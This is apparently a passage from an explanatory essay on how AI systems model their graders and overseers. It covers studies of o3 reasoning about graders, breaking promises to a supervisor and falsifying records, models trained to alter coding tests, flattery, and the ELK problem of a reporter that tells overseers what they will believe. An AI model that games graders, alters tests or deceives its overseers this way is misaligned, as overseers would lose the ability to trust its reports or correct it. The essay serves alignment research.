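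The beliefs in o3's reasoning were often vague. Its reasoning included speculation that a score might depend on certain keywords, or on how another model rated the answer's believability. It used "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably, and called overseers "watchers" or a "scoreboard". It mentioned "Redwood", apparently after the safety organisation Redwood Research, more often than it mentioned OpenAI, and used the name for many different things connected with testing or deception.

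Researchers also asked o3 to tell real conversations from tests, and it had not become noticeably better at this, even though it had become more inclined to think about testing. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes o3, at the same stage, reasoning about what testers would want it to think they wanted. That model of the testers is deep in the sense that it has many nested levels, but it contains little reliable information about any particular tester.

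### An objection to reading the transcripts this way

One critic objects that the definition of metagaming depends on what the writer of a prompt had in mind. If someone asks the shop's assistant for a refund policy "that our lawyer will approve", the lawyer's judgement is part of the task, so thinking about it wouldn't count as metagaming. The same kind of thought about an assessor would count if the person had simply asked for a refund policy, even though the assistant would still have to work out what makes a policy good.

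The critic also argues that some of the transcripts show a model struggling with a badly written question. In one, researchers asked o3 whether a passage was part of a process by which developers oversee its behaviour. A careful person might also wonder who wrote that question and what they meant. In the critic's daily use, models seldom try to score well with an imagined grader. Their annoying behaviours persist even after a user objects, which suggests fixed habits more than attempts to please a judge.

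One of the researchers replied that the concept is loose and that the post should have explained that transcript better. The transcript was meant to show reasoning too tangled to label as aligned or misaligned, and the researchers had already written in the post that metagaming does no harm in itself. The researcher also gave clearer examples, such as a model that decides not to break a rule because someone may be monitoring it, even though the task mentions no monitor. The critic accepts that models sometimes adapt to what they think a grader wants, so the two still disagree mostly about how often models do this in ordinary work.

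The objection does weaken any count of metagaming, since the count depends on which reasoning the researchers include. A count also can't show whether the reasoning affects behaviour. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests, o3 considered a growing range of theories about what earned reward, but its rate of misaligned actions was about the same at the end as at the start. To find out whether beliefs about graders affect behaviour, researchers have to change the beliefs and see whether the behaviour changes.

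### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. For example, an assistant that apologises to earn reward, rather than out of habit, would stop after learning that its grader no longer rewarded apologies.

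The method starts with a choice that has no right answer, such as whether to build a list in the programming language Python with a loop or with a more compact form called a comprehension.

1. A language model writes about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and memos, set in a world where OpenAI's grader rewards comprehensions. It writes as many again in which someone else (users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law) prefers loops. The documents never show an AI system acting on these preferences, so they contain no behaviour to copy.
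2. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model they are testing on these documents. They fine-tune a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers compare them:

grader gap = share of answers with comprehensions when the grader wants them − share when the grader wants loops

If the shares are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. The gap is zero for a model that ignores both parties and negative for one that favors the other party.

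The documents include an opposing party because models generalise from one party's wishes to another's. In early trials, when the documents described only one preference, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and wrote comprehensions.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b. They had trained one copy to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap always favoured the party that the copy had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

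They then tested o3 at four points in its ability training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, o3 increasingly sided with the grader, while its preferences among the other parties changed comparatively little.

A further experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. To finish a task, o3 needed a tool that it could unlock only by promising a supervisor never to use it. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often o3 broke its promise.

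| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before this fine-tuning. Telling it that graders reward finishing the task therefore changed little, which suggests that o3 was already acting on a similar assumption. A second test, in which o3 could falsify records, also produced a small gap early in training and a large one later.

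Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research had rewarded two models for passing coding tests in any way they could, and the models learned to alter the tests. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average grader gap was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned altering tests, so the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b had apparently learned something more general than how to alter them.

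The beliefs behind these large changes would fit in a sentence, and even a short labelled hint can change a model's answer. In the toy environment, researchers asked for one kind of number while a stray line of data labelled "reward" pointed to another. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by Højmark and colleagues, gives an example in which o3 was asked for a random odd number and answered 4. Late in its ability training, o3 also followed hints labelled "score" or "grade", but not ones labelled "cost" or "loss". It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt said that a person would review such cases. The released o3 did so less often.

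The contrastive experiments have important limits. They tested versions of o3 without safety training, from a single training run, and mostly on short programming tasks. They also measure how sensitive a model is to its beliefs about a grader, not how accurate those beliefs are. The researchers supplied the beliefs and deliberately made them false. They set aside the question of mistaken beliefs, reasoning that any model can be wrong about its target and that further training usually corrects such errors. A model could therefore have a grader gap of 100 points without having any true beliefs about its real grader.

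### A grader that is wrong on 5 tasks in 100

To see why training might produce such a coarse model, suppose the shop's developers train their assistant on 100 practice chats and want honest help in all of them. The grader gives one point for each reply it passes.

- In 95 chats, it passes an honest reply.
- In 4 chats, a typing error in the answer key makes it fail every possible reply.
- In 1 chat, the headphones are discontinued. An honest assistant would say so, but the grader passes only replies that promise a replacement.

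The table shows how well different assistants can predict whether an honest reply would pass, and how many points each can earn.

| What the assistant knows | Accuracy | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes the grader always wants what the developers want | 95% | 95 |
| Also knows about the promise | 96% | 96 |
| Also knows about the typing errors, but not the promise | 99% | 95 |
| Knows about all five | 100% | 96 |

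Knowing about the promise adds one point of accuracy and all the available gain. Knowing about the typing errors adds four points of accuracy and no gain, because nothing the assistant writes would pass. (With or without that knowledge, its models of the grader are utility equivalent.)

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever raises the score, so it would tend to teach the assistant about the promise but would give it no direct incentive to learn about the typing errors. The 99% model would do better on a test of accuracy alone, even though the 96% model is the one that leads the assistant to lie.

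### Shared errors and individual quirks

The assistant gains more from knowing about an error when more graders make it. Suppose 100 graders each score 100 chats, and each makes an error the assistant can exploit in five of them, gaining one point each time. If every grader rewards false promises of a replacement, a single rule earns 500 points, and the assistant doesn't need to know which grader it has. If each grader has a different weakness, one rule earns 5 points, and earning all 500 would take 100 rules and a way to recognise each grader.

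Errors that many graders share should be easier for an AI system to learn to exploit than one grader's quirks, because they require only a coarse model of the graders. Exploiting a quirk requires a detailed model of that particular grader, which is useful only if the grader scores a lot of the system's work.

Graders with the same answer key can be almost interchangeable. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six configurations of language models answer 24 exam questions and then grade all the answers against explicit rubrics. The answer being graded explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and the identity of the grader explained 0.2%. Removing the rubric's criteria made no measurable difference as long as the official answer remained. A system scored by these graders would gain almost nothing from modeling each one separately. However, the graders would all repeat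 any mistake in the official answers.

Other AI graders differ more. In *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (2025), some language models gave student programmers mostly failing grades, while others often gave the middle grade. A coarse model of these graders could still capture part of the difference by recording how strict each one is.

Some variation in a grader's scores can't be predicted, however detailed the model of the grader. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) measured how much a grader's scores varied when it marked the same project three times. When models revised their projects for a third round, 51% of the changes in score were within that range.

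### Flattery and remembering one user

Flattery is a natural test of this reasoning. If most human raters prefer an assistant that agrees with them, they share an error that the assistant can exploit knowing only what the rater has just said. We should therefore expect it to learn to flatter people in general before it learns what pleases each of them.

One experiment gives this some support. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* found a pattern in the internal activity of the model Qwen3.6-27B that separates prompts saying a script will check the answer from prompts saying a person will evaluate it. The researchers could push the model's activity in either direction, and pushing it towards the human grader increased flattery on three benchmarks, even though the model had no information about who that human was. The researchers are less confident in this result than in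 their main ones.

Pushing the model towards the script made it worse on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. It sometimes worked out the right answer but gave the popular wrong one, reasoning that trivia tests often mark misconceptions as correct. So a crude and false belief about graders can lower a model's score. In a commenter's follow-up, accuracy was 88.1% with a push towards the human, 79.6% with a push towards the script, and about 85% with pushes of the same size in random directions.

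The model's beliefs about grading probably don't explain all the effects of steering. The commenter found that the pattern combines who grades the answer with whether the grader rewards exact correctness or overall quality. Steering the model towards the grading script also made it more willing to let someone die in a fictional scenario, and the researchers see no reason for it to expect a script to reward that. They suspect that steering changed the model's character more broadly.

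Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) is also consistent with the model having learned only a coarse picture of users. Sonnet 5 flattered users much less than Sonnet 4.6 did, but its replies were slightly more often too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. If it had learned which users want encouragement and which want criticism, it might have reduced both problems. But two changes in one model are weak evidence, because many other things changed between the versions.

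Systems that remember their users could in principle build more detailed models of them. *The Memory Trap* (2026) studied agents that write notes after one session and use them in later ones. Some notes were about rigour and others about empathy, and the agents later graded mathematical proofs. Notes about rigour led all five models to give strong proofs lower grades, while notes about empathy led two Claude Opus models to give flawed proofs higher grades.

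All the empathy notes, and 80% to 90% of the rigour notes, contained a standing rule for future sessions. The agents had generalised from particular sessions, then applied those rules where they did harm. Because the agents were acting as graders, this is only indirect evidence about how a system models the people who grade it, but it shows that a memory of earlier sessions needn't produce a detailed model of anyone.

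### How well do models predict their graders?

No published study seems to have tested whether a model can predict the verdicts of the graders that trained it. The closest tests used other graders, and the models predicted their verdicts poorly.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) had models estimate whether finished attempts at 100 difficult programming tasks would pass hidden tests.

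| Model family | Average predicted chance of success | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini | 77% | 22% |
| Claude | 61% | 27% |

Always predicting failure would have been right for 65% to 78% of the attempts. But a model could know exactly what a test checks and still overlook a bug in the code, so the models' wrong predictions don't show that they misunderstood the tests.

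*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) avoids that difficulty by testing how well six current systems predict opinions, in this case the grades from 1 to 5 that human reviewers gave 277 research ideas for novelty. The systems averaged 18.4 out of 100 on a measure that gives each grade equal weight, about what random guessing would score. None ever predicted a 5. For ideas that reviewers had graded 1 or 2, two of the systems predicted a 3 in 48 of their 60 ratings.

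Combining several estimates and adjusting them with 215 past examples raised the score only to 24.3. The systems may still have ranked some ideas correctly while rating them too high or too low, and the reviewers' inconsistency limits how well any system can predict their judgments.

A direct test would need a laboratory's own training graders, and overall accuracy would be the wrong score. In the example of the 100 chats, the assistant that knows about the false promise predicts 96 verdicts correctly, and the one that doesn't predicts 95. The difference would be clearer in a test limited to the five chats where the grader departs from the developers' intent, because the first assistant would predict one verdict correctly and the second none. But knowing about the four typing errors would still earn a higher score than knowing about the false promise, so the researchers would also need to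 record which errors the assistant could exploit.

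## Must an AI system model its overseers closely to be honest and helpful?

The shop's manager reads a sample of the assistant's refund chats, scores them and asks it questions about them. She is one of its overseers, the people and programs that grade, monitor or correct an AI system. With a detailed model of her, the assistant could tell her whatever she will believe, true or not, which seems a reason to keep the model crude. But a crude model could lead it to misread her scores and learn to do things she doesn't want, which seems a reason to add detail.

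### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, used an imaginary vault to study the risk of deception. An AI system operates the vault's machinery to protect a diamond, and a camera films the room. Part of the system, the predictor, uses the video so far to predict what the camera will show if the system follows a possible plan. People judge the predicted videos, and the system picks plans whose videos they would like.

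Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One might keep the diamond safe, while another might let a thief take it and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. In both cases, the video appears to show a safe diamond. To predict the second video correctly, the predictor must represent the fact that a picture is blocking the view, so the information people need is somewhere inside the predictor. Getting that information out is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

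The natural approach is to add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" Developers would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training can't tell apart:

- The **direct translator** takes what the predictor has worked out about the room and puts it into human terms.
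- The **human simulator** takes only the plan and the predicted video, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and answers with that.

| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves an obvious fake picture | No | No |
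| A thief takes it and leaves a perfect picture | No | Yes |

The last case can't be in the training data, because the people labelling it would get it wrong. If the labellers make mistakes in training, the human simulator has an advantage, because it copies their mistakes.

A human simulator needs to represent how people get from evidence to belief, but it doesn't need to represent any particular person. Digital twins have difficulty predicting individuals, but that offers little protection against a human simulator, because digital twins are better at predicting typical answers.

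### What each reporter has to contain

If both reporters score equally well, training will probably find whichever is easier to learn. Their answers have a similar form:

human simulator: Answer(question, the person's beliefs given the video)

direct translator: Answer(question, *c*(the predictor's beliefs given the video))

Both reporters need Answer, which turns a set of beliefs into a reply in words. The human simulator also needs the person's prior (which events they consider likely) and a rule for what the camera would show in each situation. With these it can infer from the video what probably happened, as the person would. The direct translator instead needs *c*, a map from the predictor's model of the world to the person's. If the predictor tracks atoms, for example, *c* must specify which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond.

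Penalising complexity might give developers the direct translator, but only if *c*, a dictionary for a few concepts, is shorter than a complete account of how people reason. The length of that account doesn't depend on the predictor, while *c* grows as the predictor's concepts become less like ours. Suppose the account takes 1,000 pages. If the predictor represents the world as solid objects, *c* might take 50 pages, and the penalty would favour honesty. If it represents the world as physical fields, *c* might take 3,000 pages, and the same penalty would favour the human simulator.

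The difficulty of simulating a person therefore matters, because the easier simulation is, the sooner it becomes easier than honest translation. A language model that has learned to predict human writing has probably already learned much of what it needs to simulate a person.

Penalising computing time looks more promising. The human simulator has to simulate a person's reasoning to answer each question, while the direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. But a very large predictor might spread the relevant information over so many parts that reading them takes longer than simulating a person's reasoning about a simple case. Christiano and colleagues leave open the possibility that harder training cases would fix this. These cases would have to be hard for the simulator but not for the translator. An encrypted message, for instance, would not help, because it could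 be too hard for both.

They also considered penalising a reporter for relying on results that the predictor reaches late. The predictor usually works out that the thief takes the diamond before it works out the whole video, so an honest answer should be available sooner. Their counterexample is a careful thief who first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the tampering has worked, people will believe that the diamond is safe, even though the predictor has not yet worked out whether it is. A reporter can then avoid the penalty by predicting what people will believe.

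### 197 proposals

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published the ELK report, offered prizes for better ideas. *ELK prize results* reports that the center received 197 proposals and gave prizes to 32, although it had counterexamples to all the main families of proposals. The table lists five of these families.

| Proposal | How a dishonest reporter could get round it |
|---|---|
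| Reward answers that change with the predictor's state even when the video stays the same | Use the state as a source of random numbers to choose among situations that fit the video |
| Penalise reporters whose workings help to predict people | Scramble the human simulator so that nothing else can make use of it |
| Reward answers that help another AI system reconstruct the predictor's state | Hide a code in the answers to questions that people can't check |
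| Require similar answers for similar internal states | Exploit the fact that similar states can have opposite meanings, like two sentences that differ only by the word "not" |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | Switch to human simulation when the predictor starts using a new way of representing the world |

Most of these counterexamples assume that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating honestly, and some need further pessimistic assumptions. Nobody has shown that these assumptions hold for real systems. The Alignment Research Center rejects a proposal if it can describe any plausible case where the proposal fails, because it wants a method that works however AI systems turn out to think. A proposal that fails this test might still work in practice.

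### A proof about evaluators

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, made part of this argument precise using causal influence diagrams. These diagrams show which variables affect which others, and mark an agent's decisions and rewards separately from chance events. In this framework, an answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. When developers can't observe the correct answer, they can't reward either property directly. The reward depends instead on an evaluator:

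reward = 1 if the answer matches the evaluator's best guess, and 0 otherwise

An agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess is an evaluation simulator. This extends the idea of a human simulator to graders of any kind. Friedl and colleagues proved two results about when training produces one:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that earns the highest possible reward in all situations is an evaluation simulator.
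- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, provided that the training method has no preference among agents that earn the highest reward.

For example, an agent that learns to check computer code from an engineer's labels could learn to predict either whether the code works or what the engineer will say, even if every label is correct. These predictions differ only when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

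The result for a perfect training record shows that dishonesty is possible, not that it is likely. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, which leaves out the translation problem that could make *c* so demanding. Their impossibility result applies to training that judges an agent only by its behaviour, so developers might avoid it by examining the agent's internals.

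### Looking for truth inside a model

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that developers might use when they can't check the answers. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic or belong to its fellowship programme. Some of the methods train a probe, a simple formula that takes a model's internal activity as input, on easy true-or-false questions and then apply it to hard ones. Others use no correct answers and might, for example, search the activity for a pattern that is opposite for "yes" and "no" answers to the same question.

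One test paired a correct solution to a maths problem with an incorrect one. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with a randomly chosen one of the two solutions, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. In another test, researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct. The labels from all but one type of method matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual correctness.

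Rare problems were also hard to find. The researchers trained the methods on sequences of computer commands, at least 99% of them safe, and scored how well they ranked malicious sequences as more suspicious (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Only the probe trained on easy questions scored above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. The methods were also overconfident on questions with no factual answer. A shorter account, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that one method came to classify all politically liberal answers as correct.

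These tests show that a search for what a model considers true can instead find what somebody else believes. Canavan and colleagues warn that such a method could fail unnoticed in real use, where there would be no correct answers to reveal the mistake. The tests don't show that any model contains a human simulator, because they used Llama 3.1 models that answered without written reasoning, and the prompts stated the character's opinion openly.

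### When perfect prediction isn't enough

So far the danger has been that a system predicts its overseer too well. But perfect predictions of what someone will do can still leave a system with no idea what they want. Suppose the assistant knows for certain that the customer will refuse £20. Two explanations fit:

refusing is good for her, and she always picks the best option → she refuses

refusing is bad for her, and she always picks the worst option → she refuses

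Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They divide a person into a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and includes the person's biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also leaves the behaviour unchanged. Watching the person for longer can't help, because the proof assumes that the modeller knows what the person would do in every situation.

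Preferring the simplest explanation, the usual way to break such a tie, doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing the right explanation takes only a short extra instruction, so the reversed version is about as simple. Other explanations are simpler still, such as that the person has no goals and just happens to behave this way. A realistic account has to describe both her goals and her biases, which takes a longer program.

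All these explanations are behaviourally equivalent. Zeng and Doshi could merge such models without loss because their modeller's payoff depended on what the target did, not on what the target wanted. A helper's success depends on both. If the assistant can accept an offer on the customer's behalf, it should accept the £20 under one explanation and refuse it under the other.

To choose between them, the modeller has to make assumptions that observation can't supply, such as that people's choices usually serve their goals. Asking the customer what she wants still requires assumptions, because her reply is also behaviour, and the modeller must assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants. People make such assumptions all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

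### How wrong can the model be?

Systems that infer goals from behaviour usually assume a particular planner, often the Boltzmann model. *Human irrationality* (2021) tested this assumption on simulated people with various biases. When a robot had the correct model of a person's bias, the bias sometimes made their goals harder to infer and sometimes easier. Assuming the Boltzmann model for everyone impaired inference far more than the biases themselves did. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a poor reward because they can't see a better one further away. A robot that assumes they considered both will infer that the poor reward is nearly as good.

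A robot can also be wrong about which options a person had, a problem studied in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021). Suppose someone buys peanuts because they are the only snack she noticed. A robot that thinks she also considered the cashews will overestimate how much she likes peanuts. The harm from such errors varies widely. In the worst case, her choice serves her real goal less well than anything else on the robot's list of options, so the robot infers the opposite goal.

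Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate the model of a person has to be. They found that a small bias in behaviour can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred goals if it occurs in the worst possible place. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the damage is limited:

error in the inferred goals ≤ constant × error in the model of the person

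Halving the model's error then halves the largest possible error about goals. Experiments with simulated and human data supported this.

In the Boltzmann model, a small error can grow. With *β* set to 1, a person who picks one of two options with probability *p* must value it more than the other by ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Suppose a customer's real preferences would lead her to accept an offer 50% of the time, and a slight bias raises this to 50.9%. A modeller that doesn't know about the bias will misjudge her preferences by only 0.04. If the bias instead raises her acceptance rate from 99% to 99.9%, the error is 2.3, more than 60 times as large. A modeller can therefore tolerate a rough model of choices that could go either way, but small errors about choices people almost never make can badly distort the goals it infers.

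### What the overseer thought she saw

Another difficulty is that overseers' feedback depends on what they believe happened. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) suggests treating such feedback as a judgment of what the person thought they saw. If the system knows that people believed the hand had grasped the ball, it can learn that they want the ball to be grasped.

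Their human belief models describe behaviour as a list of features, each with some worth to the evaluator:

true value = sum over features of (amount really there × worth)

score = sum over features of (amount the evaluator believes is there × worth)

The system knows the features, how much of each is actually present, how much the evaluator believes is present, and the score. It has to work out the worth of each feature. The table simplifies one of Lang and Forré's examples, in which someone scores code that may contain a security flaw.

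| Code | What it really contains | What the evaluator believes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Works, no flaw | Works, no flaw | 1 |
| B | Works, flaw | Works, no flaw | 1 |
| C | Works, flaw | Works, flaw | −2 |

With only A and B, the system can infer that working code is worth 1 point, but it can't tell how the evaluator values flaws and could even conclude that she likes them. This ambiguity remains when a feature never affects the evaluator's beliefs. Adding C resolves it, because if working code is worth 1 point and C scores −2 overall, a flaw is worth −3. The system can then work out that B is worth −2, although the evaluator gave it 1. A system that ignored her beliefs would average the scores for B and C and conclude that a flaw is worth only −1.5 points.

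An evaluator can misjudge some cases and still teach an AI system what she wants, as long as she notices each kind of problem at least sometimes and the system knows when she has missed one.

Nobody could write down an evaluator's beliefs exactly, so Lang and Forré look for a weaker requirement. A belief model covers the evaluator's own if, for any values she might have, it can reproduce both the true value of every outcome and the score she would give it. If the covering model also leaves no ambiguity, any set of worths that fits her scores gives the true values. The covering model doesn't have to use her concepts or copy how she thinks.

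In the paper's example, a robot hand and a button are on a grid of four squares. The evaluator watches from below, so she can't tell the upper squares from the lower ones. She also doesn't care about the scene's orientation, and thinks in terms of only three arrangements. A model that lists all 16 positions separately still covers hers, whether or not it assumes that rotated and mirrored positions have the same value. With that assumption, her scores are enough to determine what she wants. Without it, the model could wrongly conclude that one of two mirrored positions is better, and her scores couldn't correct the mistake because she can't see the difference.

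A model that makes more distinctions than the evaluator's is safe only with enough feedback or sound assumptions to determine how much those distinctions matter. If a model makes too few, it may be unable to represent what the evaluator cares about.

Lang and Forré also propose a way to build a covering model in practice:

1. Take a capable AI model, and use its internal activity as the description of what really happened.
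2. Make a version that shares the evaluator's blind spots, either by prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator or by using a less capable copy from earlier in training.
3. Find a formula that predicts the evaluator's scores from that version's internal activity.
4. Apply the same formula to the capable model's activity, to estimate how she would have scored the behaviour if she had understood it.

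They haven't tested this, and they consider the imitation of blind spots its most speculative part. A prompt might change a model's answers without changing its internal activity. The imitation may also be too generic, as GPT-5.4's imitation of GPT-4o was, though a generic imitation might still be good enough for blind spots that most evaluators share.

### What helps can also deceive

The version of the model that includes the evaluator's blind spots is close to a human simulator. Lang and Forré would use it to interpret her feedback, while the dishonest reporter in the vault uses much the same knowledge to answer her questions. Other facts about an overseer also have both uses.

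| What the system knows about the overseer | How it helps | How it could deceive |
|---|---|---|
| What her words mean | It can answer the question she asked | Little use without the facts below |
| What she wants | It can choose the right action | It knows which false news would please her |
| What she already knows | It can tell her what she is missing | It knows which lies she would recognise |
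| What she would conclude from the evidence, including her blind spots | It can correct for her mistaken feedback | It knows which lies she would believe |
| Her habits and moods | It can explain things in a way that suits her | It can flatter her |

Answering a factual question honestly requires only the first row of the table. Helping the overseer usually requires several other rows. To learn from her mistaken scores, a system needs the same knowledge of her blind spots that would be most useful for deceiving her.

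Keeping the system's model of her crude would therefore make it less helpful, and might not make it honest. The thief's plan works on anyone who trusts the camera, and one-sentence beliefs changed o3's behaviour, so even a simple belief about a grader can be enough to act on. Honesty depends more on whether the system answers from its own beliefs about the world or from its predictions of what she believes.

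Suppose the manager asks the assistant whether a refund has gone through. Her screen shows "sent", but the bank has rejected the payment. To answer honestly, the assistant has to know that she is asking whether the customer has the money, and tell her that the customer doesn't. To be more helpful, it should also warn her that the screen is wrong, which requires knowing what she can see and what she would conclude from it. A dishonest assistant could use the same knowledge to mislead her by answering "yes".
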